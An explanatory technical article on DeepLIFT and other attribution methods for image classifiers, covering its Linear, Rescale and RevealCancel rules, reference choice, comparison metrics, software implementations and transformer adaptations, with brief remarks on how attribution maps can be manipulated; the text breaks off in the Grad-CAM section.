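# DeepLIFT and other attribution methods for image classifiers, and how their explanations can be manipulated

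## What an attribution method claims to explain

An attribution method assigns each input feature of a machine-learning model a number for its share in one of the model's outputs. For an image classifier, the features are pixels. The numbers, laid out in the shape of the image, form an attribution map, also called a heatmap or saliency map. These maps are popular because a modern classifier has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading the parameters why it labeled a particular photograph "dog".

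DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) is one of the best-known attribution methods. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* as a fix for two faults in the simplest attribution, the gradient. It is still a standard method, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey it alongside the main related methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Since 2017, researchers have shown that attribution maps can be manipulated by altering the image or the model without changing the prediction.

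### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one score for each class. The image is a list of numbers, one per pixel (or one per pixel and colour channel). The last linear layer outputs scores called logits, which can be any real numbers. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one.

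An image classifier computes its logits from the pixels through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. In most of the networks discussed here, that function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

The gradient of a logit with respect to the pixels gives the rate at which the logit changes as each pixel changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all these rates in a single backward pass, so the gradient was a natural first attribution that required little computation. Early saliency maps showed the gradient's absolute value, which marks the pixels to which the logit is most sensitive but hides whether a pixel counts for or against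 the class.

Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids distortions that arise because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a logit has no upper limit. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with a sigmoid, the two-class counterpart of the softmax, applied to x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 0, the output is 0.5. If x₁ alone rises to 50, the output rises to almost exactly 1, so x₁ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. If both inputs rise to 100, the output is still almost exactly 1, so each gets 0.25. The credit for x₁ is halved even though its value has doubled, because the two inputs share an increase that can't get any larger.

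### A sum that stands in for a network

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution as the contribution of one input feature to a chosen output, usually the score of the correct class. Attribution maps conventionally show pixels that raise the score in red and pixels that lower it in blue.

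"Contribution" can mean two things, which Ancona and colleagues illustrate with a linear model. The model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which makes the second investment look far more important. But if the investor put 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 100. Both descriptions are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each sum, while the products 1.05·x₁ and 10·x₂ measure how much of the total comes from each investment. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attributions, which is slightly confusing because both concern a single input.

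Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the second idea a general form. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right, the explanation model: any interpretable approximation of the original model. For a large group of methods, DeepLIFT included, it has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Each z′ᵢ is a switch that is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The number φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the total when every switch is off. A separate rule converts the switches into an image for the classifier. In LIME, another method in the group, turning a switch off replaces a patch of the image with an average of neighbouring pixels. In DeepLIFT, turning a switch off sets the feature to its value in a reference, a neutral input that the user chooses, so φ₀ is the classifier's output at the reference.

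With all switches on, the formula's sum should equal the network's output for this image, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. With all switches off, DeepLIFT's sum equals the output at the reference. The formula isn't guaranteed to match the network at other switch settings, and another image needs a new set of φᵢ. Local accuracy fixes the total but not how it is divided among the pixels, so a method that assigned the entire difference between these two outputs to one corner pixel would satisfy it. Lundberg and Lee show that two further conditions leave only one possible division, the Shapley values of game theory.

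Sarpong and Commey illustrate the limits of attribution with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the reference (0, 0), two standard methods both give each input ½. The resulting explanation model, ½z′₁ + ½z′₂, is correct when both inputs are present or both are absent. With only the first input present, it returns ½, but the true output is 0 because the product is 0 when either input is 0. If the reference is (1, 0) instead, the attribution becomes (0, 1), because only the second input differs from the reference. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither attribution is wrong. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". A heatmap printed without its reference therefore omits information needed to interpret it.

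### Where plain gradients go wrong

A gradient describes the network's behaviour in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of the image. This makes it unreliable as an attribution wherever the network's output is flat or its slope changes abruptly.

A gradient map can miss important inputs where a function has saturated, meaning its output has levelled off. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would show x as irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Shrikumar and colleagues use a version with two inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), at the point where both equal 1. The gradient is zero for both inputs, and deleting one input to see what happens also fails, because the other keeps the output at 1. Both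 of a dog's ears would be in this position if a classifier could recognise the dog from either one. DeepLIFT avoids the problem by measuring each unit's difference from its value at the reference, which can be large even where the gradient is zero.

This abrupt change of slope is the thresholding problem. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs max(0, x − 10). Below x = 10, the output and the gradient are both zero. Above 10, the gradient is 1. A common refinement of the plain gradient, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the value of its input, which makes the problem worse here. At x = 9.99, it gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.01, it gives x a score of 10.01 and the bias a score of −10. These add up to the output, 0.01, but the map can't show the bias's score because the bias is not a pixel. A viewer would therefore see the importance of x jump from 0 to 10.01 when the input rose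 by only 0.02 and the output by 0.01. The contribution of x would be 0.01 if it were measured as a difference from a reference of zero.

These small networks show that the faults can occur. It is less clear how often they distort real maps, and the evidence from Shrikumar and colleagues is mixed. In a network trained on simulated DNA sequences, gradient × input scores rose suddenly once the match to a known pattern was strong enough, then differed little between good matches and better ones, which is roughly the behavior expected from thresholding. On the MNIST handwritten digits, gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, a method that avoids both faults. Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on those images.

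### Measuring how far two maps differ

In most experiments on attribution maps, a researcher computes a map, changes the image or the model, computes the map again and measures how much the two maps differ. If the image changed, the researcher also has to show that the old and new images look alike. The choice of measure matters more than one might expect.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used two measures that are still in use. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all pixels by attribution in each map and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Kendall's rank correlation is similar, and *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines it as the proportion of pairs of features that have the same order in both maps. Both correlations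 give background pixels the same weight as pixels of the object. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median Spearman correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 without any manipulation.

Whether two attribution maps count as similar can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of an image classifier with random ones, starting from the top layers, and compared the maps before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the maps still looked similar when compared by the rank correlation of their absolute values. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

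Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels in one map that are also among the k highest in the other. It covers only the pixels that a viewer would notice. The result depends on k, partly because larger sets of pixels overlap more by chance. Two unrelated maps will share about 5 per cent of their top 5 per cent, and about 25 per cent of their top quarter. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore reports the overlap at four thresholds, from 5 to 25 per cent. A top-k figure is close to meaningless without both k and the size of the image.

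The structural similarity index, SSIM, comes from a different trade. Engineers use it chiefly to grade compressed pictures and video. As Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021), it moves a small window across both images and compares brightness, contrast and structure at each position. If the two windows have means m and n, variances s² and t², and covariance c, the local score is

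(2mn + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((m² + n² + C₁)(s² + t² + C₂))

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. SSIM is the average over all windows. It equals 1 only when the images are identical, and it rarely drops below 0. Different software packages use different windows and scalings, so SSIM values from two papers may not be comparable.

SSIM is a reasonable way to show that two photographs look alike, the use closest to its original purpose, but it has a serious weakness when used to compare maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that the weakness comes from the covariance in the formula. If two maps consist of unrelated noise, their covariance is near zero, and so is the score. A method that produces noisy maps will therefore get a low SSIM between almost any two of them, whether or not anything important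 changed, and gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise. *SAFARI* (2022) reached a similar judgement from examples in which SSIM tracked the visible difference between maps worst and the ordinary Pearson correlation of pixel values did better. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference per pixel, was precise but varied greatly with the image and its size.

Many studies report several measures. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), for instance, applies SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error to both the images and the maps. This is sensible, since a low SSIM between maps deserves little weight on its own. Even a good measure doesn't show why a map changed. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) stresses that a map may change because the attribution method is unstable, or because the network is poorly trained and the map accurately reflects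 this.

### What people want from the maps

According to Adebayo and colleagues, people hope to use explanations to find errors in a model, expose bias and meet regulatory requirements. Lundberg and Lee put the trust of ordinary users first. These uses fall roughly into debugging, user trust and audit, which place different requirements on an attribution map.

An engineer debugging a classifier might want to know whether it recognises cows by the grass under them. A saliency map can help only if it depends on what the model learned, since a map that would look the same for a broken model can't help find the fault. Yet Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a classical filter that uses no model or training data, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

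An explanation must also be stable to be trusted. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software classifies a tissue image as malignant and highlights one region. If an indistinguishable image gets the same diagnosis with a different region highlighted, the doctor has no good reason to take a biopsy from either region. They also observe that users tend to read a map causally, as if the tumour were malignant because of the highlighted region. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods support that reading only under assumptions about the data, which studies rarely state. More stability is not always better, however. Nielsen and colleagues want a map to stay stable under small changes to the image that don't affect the decision, but to change when an attack on the image alters the decision.

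In an audit, an outsider such as a regulator uses explanations to check a model that someone else built. Nielsen and colleagues connect this with European data protection law, which they read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. An auditor needs everything the engineer needs, plus some assurance that the map is hard to fake, because whoever supplies the model or the images may have a stake in the result. Someone can manipulate the map by changing the image slightly (input manipulation) or by changing the classifier itself (model manipulation), in both cases without changing the predictions.

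## How DeepLIFT computes its scores

DeepLIFT needs a trained network, an image, a reference image and an output to explain. It runs the network on both images, records the activation of every unit in each run and calculates the differences. Then it works back from the output to the pixels in a single pass, as backpropagation does. At each unit, it divides the difference in activation among the unit's inputs according to a small set of rules. Versions of DeepLIFT with different rules can produce quite different attribution maps for the same prediction.

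### Differences and multipliers

Let t be the output, t⁰ its value on the reference, and Δt = t − t⁰. Each pixel xᵢ has a difference Δxᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ in the same way. So does every hidden unit, whose reference activation is the value it takes when the reference image goes through the network. Shrikumar and colleagues require the contributions, written here as C(xᵢ→t), to satisfy

Σᵢ C(xᵢ→t) = Δt

DeepLIFT's contribution scores must add up to the difference between the network's output for an input and its output for a reference input, a property called summation-to-delta. For example, if a photograph gets a logit of 9 for "dog" and the reference gets 2, the contributions of all the pixels must add up to 7. The contributions of any layer of hidden units must add up to the same difference if those units are necessary and sufficient to compute the output.

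What travels backwards through the network is a multiplier, the contribution divided by the input's difference from its reference:

m(x→t) = C(x→t) / Δx

A multiplier is a rate of change, like the gradient, but taken over the whole step from the reference to the actual input. Multipliers also combine across layers as derivatives do. If inputs xᵢ feed hidden units yⱼ, which in turn feed z, then

m(xᵢ→z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

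This chain rule for multipliers is a definition, justified because it preserves summation-to-delta across layers. When both sides are multiplied by Δxᵢ and summed over all i, the terms Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ→yⱼ) for each j add up to Δyⱼ, because the lower layer satisfies summation-to-delta. The right side is then Σⱼ Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ→z), which equals Δz because the upper layer satisfies it too. So if a rule satisfies summation-to-delta at each unit, the scores in the finished map also add up to Δz.

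DeepLIFT takes little compute because it calculates its scores in a single backward pass. A method that covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the output needs a separate forward pass for every patch.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

Fully connected and convolutional layers compute weighted sums, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the difference and leaves Δy = Σᵢ wᵢΔxᵢ. The Linear rule gives each input its own term of this sum:

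C(xᵢ→y) = wᵢΔxᵢ, and so m(xᵢ→y) = wᵢ

A bias never gets any credit, which disposes of the −10 that gradient × input assigned to one in the thresholding example.

A nonlinearity such as ReLU has one input, so by summation-to-delta the whole of Δy belongs to that input. The Rescale rule sets

m(x→y) = Δy / Δx

On a graph of the function, this ratio is the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point, whereas the gradient is the slope of the tangent at the actual point. When x is very close to its reference, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative instead. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with these two rules is equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the line's slope in place of each nonlinearity's derivative, followed by multiplication by Δxᵢ. Most current software relies on this equivalence.

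The saturated function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) shows both rules at work. Call the ReLU's input h and its output r. On the reference (0, 0), h is 1, r is 1 and y is 0. At (1, 1), h is −1, r is 0 and y is 1. The differences are Δh = −2, Δr = −1 and Δy = 1. Going backwards:

- From y to r, the weight is −1, so the multiplier is −1.
- From r to h, Rescale gives Δr/Δh = (−1)/(−2) = 0.5. The gradient here is zero.
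- From h to each input, the weight is −1.

The product is (−1)(0.5)(−1) = 0.5. Each input differs from its reference by 1, so each contributes 0.5, and the two contributions add up to Δy = 1.

### Inputs that cancel each other

Rescale does less well when one input offsets another inside a nonlinearity. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers as min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). Between the reference (0, 0) and the point (5, 3), the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. The first input reaches the output directly with multiplier 1 and through the ReLU with multiplier −1, so its total multiplier is 0. The second input reaches the output only through the ReLU, with multiplier (−1)(1)(−1) = 1. Multiplying by each input's difference from the reference gives the first input a score of 0 and the second a score of 3.

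The sum is correct, but i₁ appears irrelevant in the map, although the output would be 0 if i₁ were 0. Gradient × input and integrated gradients give the same one-sided scores. A small change in the inputs can also reverse the scores. Rescale returns (0, 5) at (5.01, 5) and (5, 0) at (5, 5.01), although the output is 5 both times.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed the RevealCancel rule for this case. It splits every difference into a positive and a negative part, Δx = Δx⁺ + Δx⁻, and asks what each part would do to the nonlinearity with and without the other:

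Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δx⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δx⁻ for the negative part. The terms Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are each the average of a part's effect when it is added first and its effect when it is added second, so they are the Shapley values of a two-player game.

In the example, the ReLU's input has Δx⁺ = 5 from i₁ and Δx⁻ = −3 from i₂. The positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5 if it is added first and from 0 to 2 if it is added second, an average change of 3.5. The negative part has no effect if it is added first, since the output is already 0, and lowers the output from 5 to 2 if it is added second, an average change of −1.5. The ReLU enters the final output with a minus sign, so i₁ gets 5 directly and −3.5 through the ReLU, a total of 1.5, and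 i₂ gets −(−1.5) = 1.5. RevealCancel therefore returns (1.5, 1.5), and in general it gives each input half of the minimum.

For this to work across a whole network, the linear layers must also track positive and negative contributions separately. The positive part of Δy is the sum of the terms wᵢΔxᵢ that are above zero, and the negative part is the sum of those below. An input with Δxᵢ = 0 may still contain positive and negative parts that cancel, so the rule assigns half its weight to each part of Δy. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) points out that positive and negative relevance can still influence each other in the linear layers, where a negative weight turns one into the other.

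RevealCancel has a drawback too, because it can assign scores to noise that had no effect on the output. Suppose a ReLU's input is −10 on the reference, and the actual image adds 12 through some inputs and subtracts 6 through others. The input is now −4, so the ReLU outputs 0 for both images, and Rescale gives every input a score of zero. RevealCancel assigns +1 to the positive part and −1 to the negative part, because the positive part alone would have raised the input to +2. These scores are informative if the 12 reflects real evidence that other inputs suppressed, but they add noise to the map if the 12 is itself noise that never reached the threshold.

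### Choosing a reference

A pixel's attribution is its multiplier times Δxᵢ, so a pixel that equals its reference always gets zero. The choice of reference therefore determines which pixels can get attribution. On MNIST, Shrikumar and colleagues used an image of all zeros, which matches the black background of the digits. The blank space that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 therefore gets no attribution, however much the classifier relies on it. A black reference would likewise give no attribution to a black cat in a colour photograph.

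*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference as the only crucial setting besides the rule for nonlinearities. Shrikumar and colleagues advised choosing it by asking, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA, they used either the expected frequency of each letter at every position or shuffled copies of the sequence, averaging the results over several shuffles. Natural images have no such obvious neutral input.

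Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the inventors' own software, recommends as a rule of thumb a reference that keeps the properties the user doesn't care about and scrambles the ones the user does. It also reports a comparison on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. With a blurred copy of the image as the reference, the outlines of objects stood out. With a black reference, the maps were more confusing, possibly because the network was also highlighting colour. This fits the rule of thumb, since blurring keeps the rough colours and removes the edges. It also means that the blurred reference gave clearer maps partly because it left out the effect of colour.

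*Captum*, the paper on Meta's attribution library for PyTorch, lists black images, white images and the average of the two as other common choices. The library uses zeros if the user supplies no reference. Zero doesn't always mean black, because many image pipelines subtract the average colour during preprocessing, which makes zero represent that average. In *Not Just A Black Box*, which presented the first version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) used zeros as the reference for a set of 64 × 64 photographs preprocessed in this way.

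A user can also average the maps from several references, which takes one backward pass per reference. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) averages over four images of random noise. Averaging reduces the dependence on any single reference, but the user still has to choose what kind of image to average over. The Kundaje Lab recommends checking that the network's output on the reference is as expected, because every contribution is relative to that output. It still lists the best choice of reference as an open problem.

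### Choosing an output and a layer

Explaining the logit avoids the shrinking credit of the sigmoid example, but it brings a difficulty of its own. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. A pixel that raises every class's logit by 3 would look important for each class while doing nothing for the prediction. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore subtract the mean contribution over all n classes:

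C′(x→cᵢ) = C(x→cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x→cⱼ)

Suppose a pixel contributes 4, 4 and 1 to three classes. Subtracting the mean, 3, gives corrected contributions of 1, 1 and −2. The pixel now counts as evidence against the third class, which is right because it supports the other two more. The corrected contributions of all the pixels add up to the change in the difference between the class's logit and the average logit. Subtracting the mean across classes from the weights that lead into the softmax, as the 2016 version did, gives the same result. A map without this correction shows contributions to the class's logit alone, and the colours of some of its pixels may be reversed.

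The features needn't be pixels either. Kundaje Lab notes that some vision tasks give better results with scores for a higher convolutional layer. In *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, Jung and Oh (2021) apply the Rescale rule from the logit back to the last convolutional layer only, add up the contributions within each of that layer's activation maps, and use the sums as weights to combine the maps into one heatmap. They did this partly for accuracy, because DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values, and the approximation tends to get worse as the backward pass goes through more overlapping nonlinear layers. VGG networks have few such layers above the last convolutional layer, and ResNets have none. Jung and Oh proved that the Rescale contributions exactly equal the Shapley values when the rest of the network is linear. The resulting map is much blurrier than a pixel map,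 because the last convolutional layer has a much lower resolution than the image.

### The original tests

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on handwritten digits and simulated DNA, using small networks with two convolutional layers each. The 2016 version had shown maps for photographs, from a VGG16 network with 200 classes, but only for visual comparison.

The digit classifier was correct on 99.2 per cent of the MNIST test images. The task was to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, for example an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, the experimenters subtracted its score for the target class from its score for the original class. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of the 784 (20 per cent). They then measured how much this changed the log-odds between the two classes over 1,000 test images. A method that finds the strokes an 8 has and a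 3 lacks should produce a large change when an 8 is turned into a 3.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the backpropagation methods. Integrated gradients did no better with ten steps than with five, so more steps probably wouldn't have brought it level with DeepLIFT. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU, was poor at telling classes apart. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made DeepLIFT worse.

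The test suits DeepLIFT fairly well because erasing a pixel sets it to zero, which is also the reference value, so the experiment measures roughly what DeepLIFT is meant to estimate. Integrated gradients used the same reference and gradient × input uses it implicitly, so the comparison with those two is fair. But we can infer little from the result about blurred references or about images where a black pixel is not neutral.

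The DNA experiment shows more clearly why the choice of rule matters. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted short patterns to which two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind. A quarter of the sequences contained both kinds of pattern, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. They trained one network to answer three yes-or-no questions about each sequence: whether it contained both patterns, whether it contained GATA1's, and whether it contained TAL1's. For each test sequence, they took the five best matches to each pattern and added up the scores that each method gave to the letters in each match. A good method should give a TAL1 pattern a high score for the TAL1 question, a low score for the GATA1 question, and a high score for the joint question, which should be higher still if GATA1's pattern is also present.

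When the question was whether TAL1 and GATA1 patterns were both present, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less, even though the answer can't be "yes" without a TAL1 match. The question is a logical AND, which behaves much like a minimum, and these three methods give all the credit for a minimum to one input. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer eliminated these errors. Guided backpropagation multiplied by the input also avoided them, but it gave TAL1 patterns positive scores for the GATA1 question, where they are irrelevant.

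Using RevealCancel in every layer worked best for the digits but added noise here. The cleanest results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional units act as pattern detectors, so the input to a detector that doesn't fire may be just noise. The earlier example had an inactive ReLU of this kind, where Rescale assigns nothing to the inputs and RevealCancel assigns +1 and −1.

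The two experiments favour different settings. Kundaje Lab's software offers both, using the mixture by default for genomics and RevealCancel throughout for the MNIST example. Neither experiment shows which setting is better for a large photograph classifier.

### What current software computes

Most people who run DeepLIFT today do not have that choice. Kundaje Lab's code supports only simple networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers with standard activations, and its last listed tests used a 1.x version of the TensorFlow framework. For other architectures, Kundaje Lab refers users to Captum, DeepExplain (the software of Ancona and colleagues) or the SHAP library, whose DeepExplainer grew out of Lundberg and Lee's work. All three implement DeepLIFT by overriding gradients, and none of them has RevealCancel. The rule is hard to implement this way because ordinary backpropagation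 carries one number per unit, while RevealCancel needs separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts. According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* will support the rule in a later release. The R package innsight, from the German research institute BIPS, is an exception and offers both rules.

A map labelled "DeepLIFT" in a recent paper is therefore usually a Rescale map, which can miss inputs whose effects cancel out. Kundaje Lab describes the DeepExplain and SHAP versions as identical to the original method with Rescale for fully connected layers, convolutions and one-input nonlinearities. SHAP's version also averages over a set of background images, so its contributions add up to the difference between the output for the explained image and the average output on that set.

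The implementations differ on operations that the 2017 rules do not cover, such as max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several neighbouring activations. The 2016 version assigned the whole difference in the maximum to the input that is largest in the actual image. This can fail because that input may not have changed from the reference even though the maximum has. SHAP and Captum instead assign the difference either to that input or to the one that is largest in the reference. Captum's code chooses the first if the maximum went up from the reference to the actual image, and the second if it went down. The chosen input has then always changed in the same direction as the maximum, so dividing by Δx is safe.

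Captum applies its rules to the common activation functions, max-pooling, the softmax, products, quotients and matrix multiplication, and uses the ordinary gradient for everything else. PyHealth, a library for medical prediction, applies its rules only to activations that act on one number at a time and uses gradients for the rest. A gradient is exact for a linear operation but generally breaks summation-to-delta for any other, and the user may not notice because the software still returns a picture. Captum can report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual difference in output, called the convergence delta. It also stops with an error if a network uses the same activation module twice, so the programmer has to rewrite the network first.

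A small convergence delta shows only that the total is right. Captum's rule for a direct call to the minimum function splits the credit evenly. At (5, 3), with a reference of zeros, it gives (1.5, 1.5), the same scores as RevealCancel. If the programmer writes the same minimum as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), Captum applies Rescale to the ReLU and gives (0, 3). The two networks have the same output for every input, and the convergence delta is zero for both. Because the map depends on how the function is written, someone could change the map without changing any prediction.

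### Adapting the rules to transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Each of its attention layers then replaces every patch's numbers with a weighted average over all patches. The layer computes the weights from the image, which is a problem for the Linear rule because that rule assumes the weights are the same in both runs.

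The 2016 version already contained a suitable rule for products, which the 2017 paper left out. If y = ab, then

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first two terms belong to a and b respectively. The third arises only because both changed, so the rule splits it equally between them. The multiplier for a is then b⁰ + ½Δb, the average of b's reference and actual values, and the multiplier for b is a⁰ + ½Δa. Captum applies the same rule to the matrix multiplications in attention. For a single product, the rule gives the same attributions as Shapley values.

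In early adaptations, researchers had to do this work by hand. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019) applied DeepLIFT to BERT, a transformer for text, to study how it answers questions. PyTorch at the time could not attach custom rules to modules as complex as BERT's, so the researchers wrote their own backward pass. They also changed the order of the calculation, because computing the multipliers during the forward pass took too much memory.

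Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, is another obstacle. It subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so every output depends on every input. Captum has no DeepLIFT rule for layer normalisation or for the fused attention function, which runs a whole attention layer as a single fast operation. If a vision transformer uses either, Captum applies plain gradients at those points, so the resulting map mixes DeepLIFT with gradient attribution.

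Kakati and Puhan supply the missing rule for normalisation. They treat normalisation as the product of the centred activations and a scale factor, which is one over the standard deviation. The product rule splits the difference in output between these two factors. They then pass the scale factor's share back through the variance to the activations, using Rescale for the step between scale factor and variance. The total stays exact at every stage. Their model, VMamba, is a state-space network, which scans the image as a sequence and carries a memory along. Although VMamba is not a transformer, their rules for layer normalisation, products and GELU, the usual activation function in transformers, cover operations that transformers also use. They depart from DeepLIFT in places. In convolutions, for example, they replace the Linear rule with one from a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation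 (LRP), which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's difference.

*HiLRP* (2026), an LRP method for vision transformers, avoids the products. It treats the attention weights and the normalisation denominators as constants during the backward pass, which makes both operations linear. This simplifies the calculation, but a patch gets no credit for its influence on where the network attends. A reference-based product rule does assign that credit, though the even split is a convention rather than a property of the network.

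In tests on VMamba, the contributions computed by Kakati and Puhan's method added up to the logit difference to within floating-point precision. They measured faithfulness by replacing pixels in order of attribution and tracking how the prediction changed. Their maps did better than those of an LRP method for the same kind of network when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, but only about as well when they were replaced with a blurred copy. They also intervened on the internal mechanisms to which their method assigns contributions, and the effects were not additive, even though the contributions are. Kakati and Puhan conclude that an exact decomposition of the logit does not establish what would happen if one of its parts were removed.

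## Other attribution methods and their relation to DeepLIFT

Attribution methods differ even on a function as simple as the minimum of two numbers. At (5, 3), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the two inputs attributions of (0, 3), and its RevealCancel rule gives them (1.5, 1.5). Other methods give one of these answers or a third, depending on how they define a contribution. In the formulas below, S is the logit being explained, x is the image, x⁰ is the reference and Rᵢ is the attribution of pixel i.

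### Gradients at one point and along a path

A gradient map needs only the image and a class:

Rᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

One forward and one backward pass produce a number for every pixel. For the function min(x, y) at (5, 3), the result is (0, 1), because a small change in the larger input doesn't change the output.

Gradient × input costs the same:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

This gives (0, 3). *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) identifies it as a first-order Taylor approximation around an input of all zeros. It estimates what each pixel adds compared with zero, assuming the slope stays the same between the image and zero, and ignores interactions between pixels.

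Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids the assumption of a constant slope. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x⁰ + α(x − x⁰))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to S(x) − S(x⁰), because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in S. On the line from (0, 0) to (5, 3), the second input is always the smaller, so the attributions are again (0, 3).

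Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, computing a gradient at each step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total to within 5 per cent of the correct value, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They also applied the method, with a black reference, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions got positive attributions and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network was relying on the boundaries.

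### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP takes an image and a trained network, with no explicit reference. It starts with the logit and passes that amount back through the layers as "relevance", dividing it at each unit in proportion to what the unit's inputs supplied. If unit i has activation aᵢ and sends zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)), with zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

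The small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero, and the rule is known as ε-LRP. The relevance that reaches the pixels is the attribution map, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute.

With this rule, LRP conserves relevance from layer to layer only if one counts the share that goes to the biases, although descriptions of LRP often stress conservation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and advises users to justify the choice for each layer. Some of the other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, so a finding about one version of LRP may not hold for another.

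### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the activation maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, usually the last. Each activation map is a small grid that records where in the image the layer detected a certain pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the logit over its positions and adds the grids together:

M = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ), with αₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ over all positions

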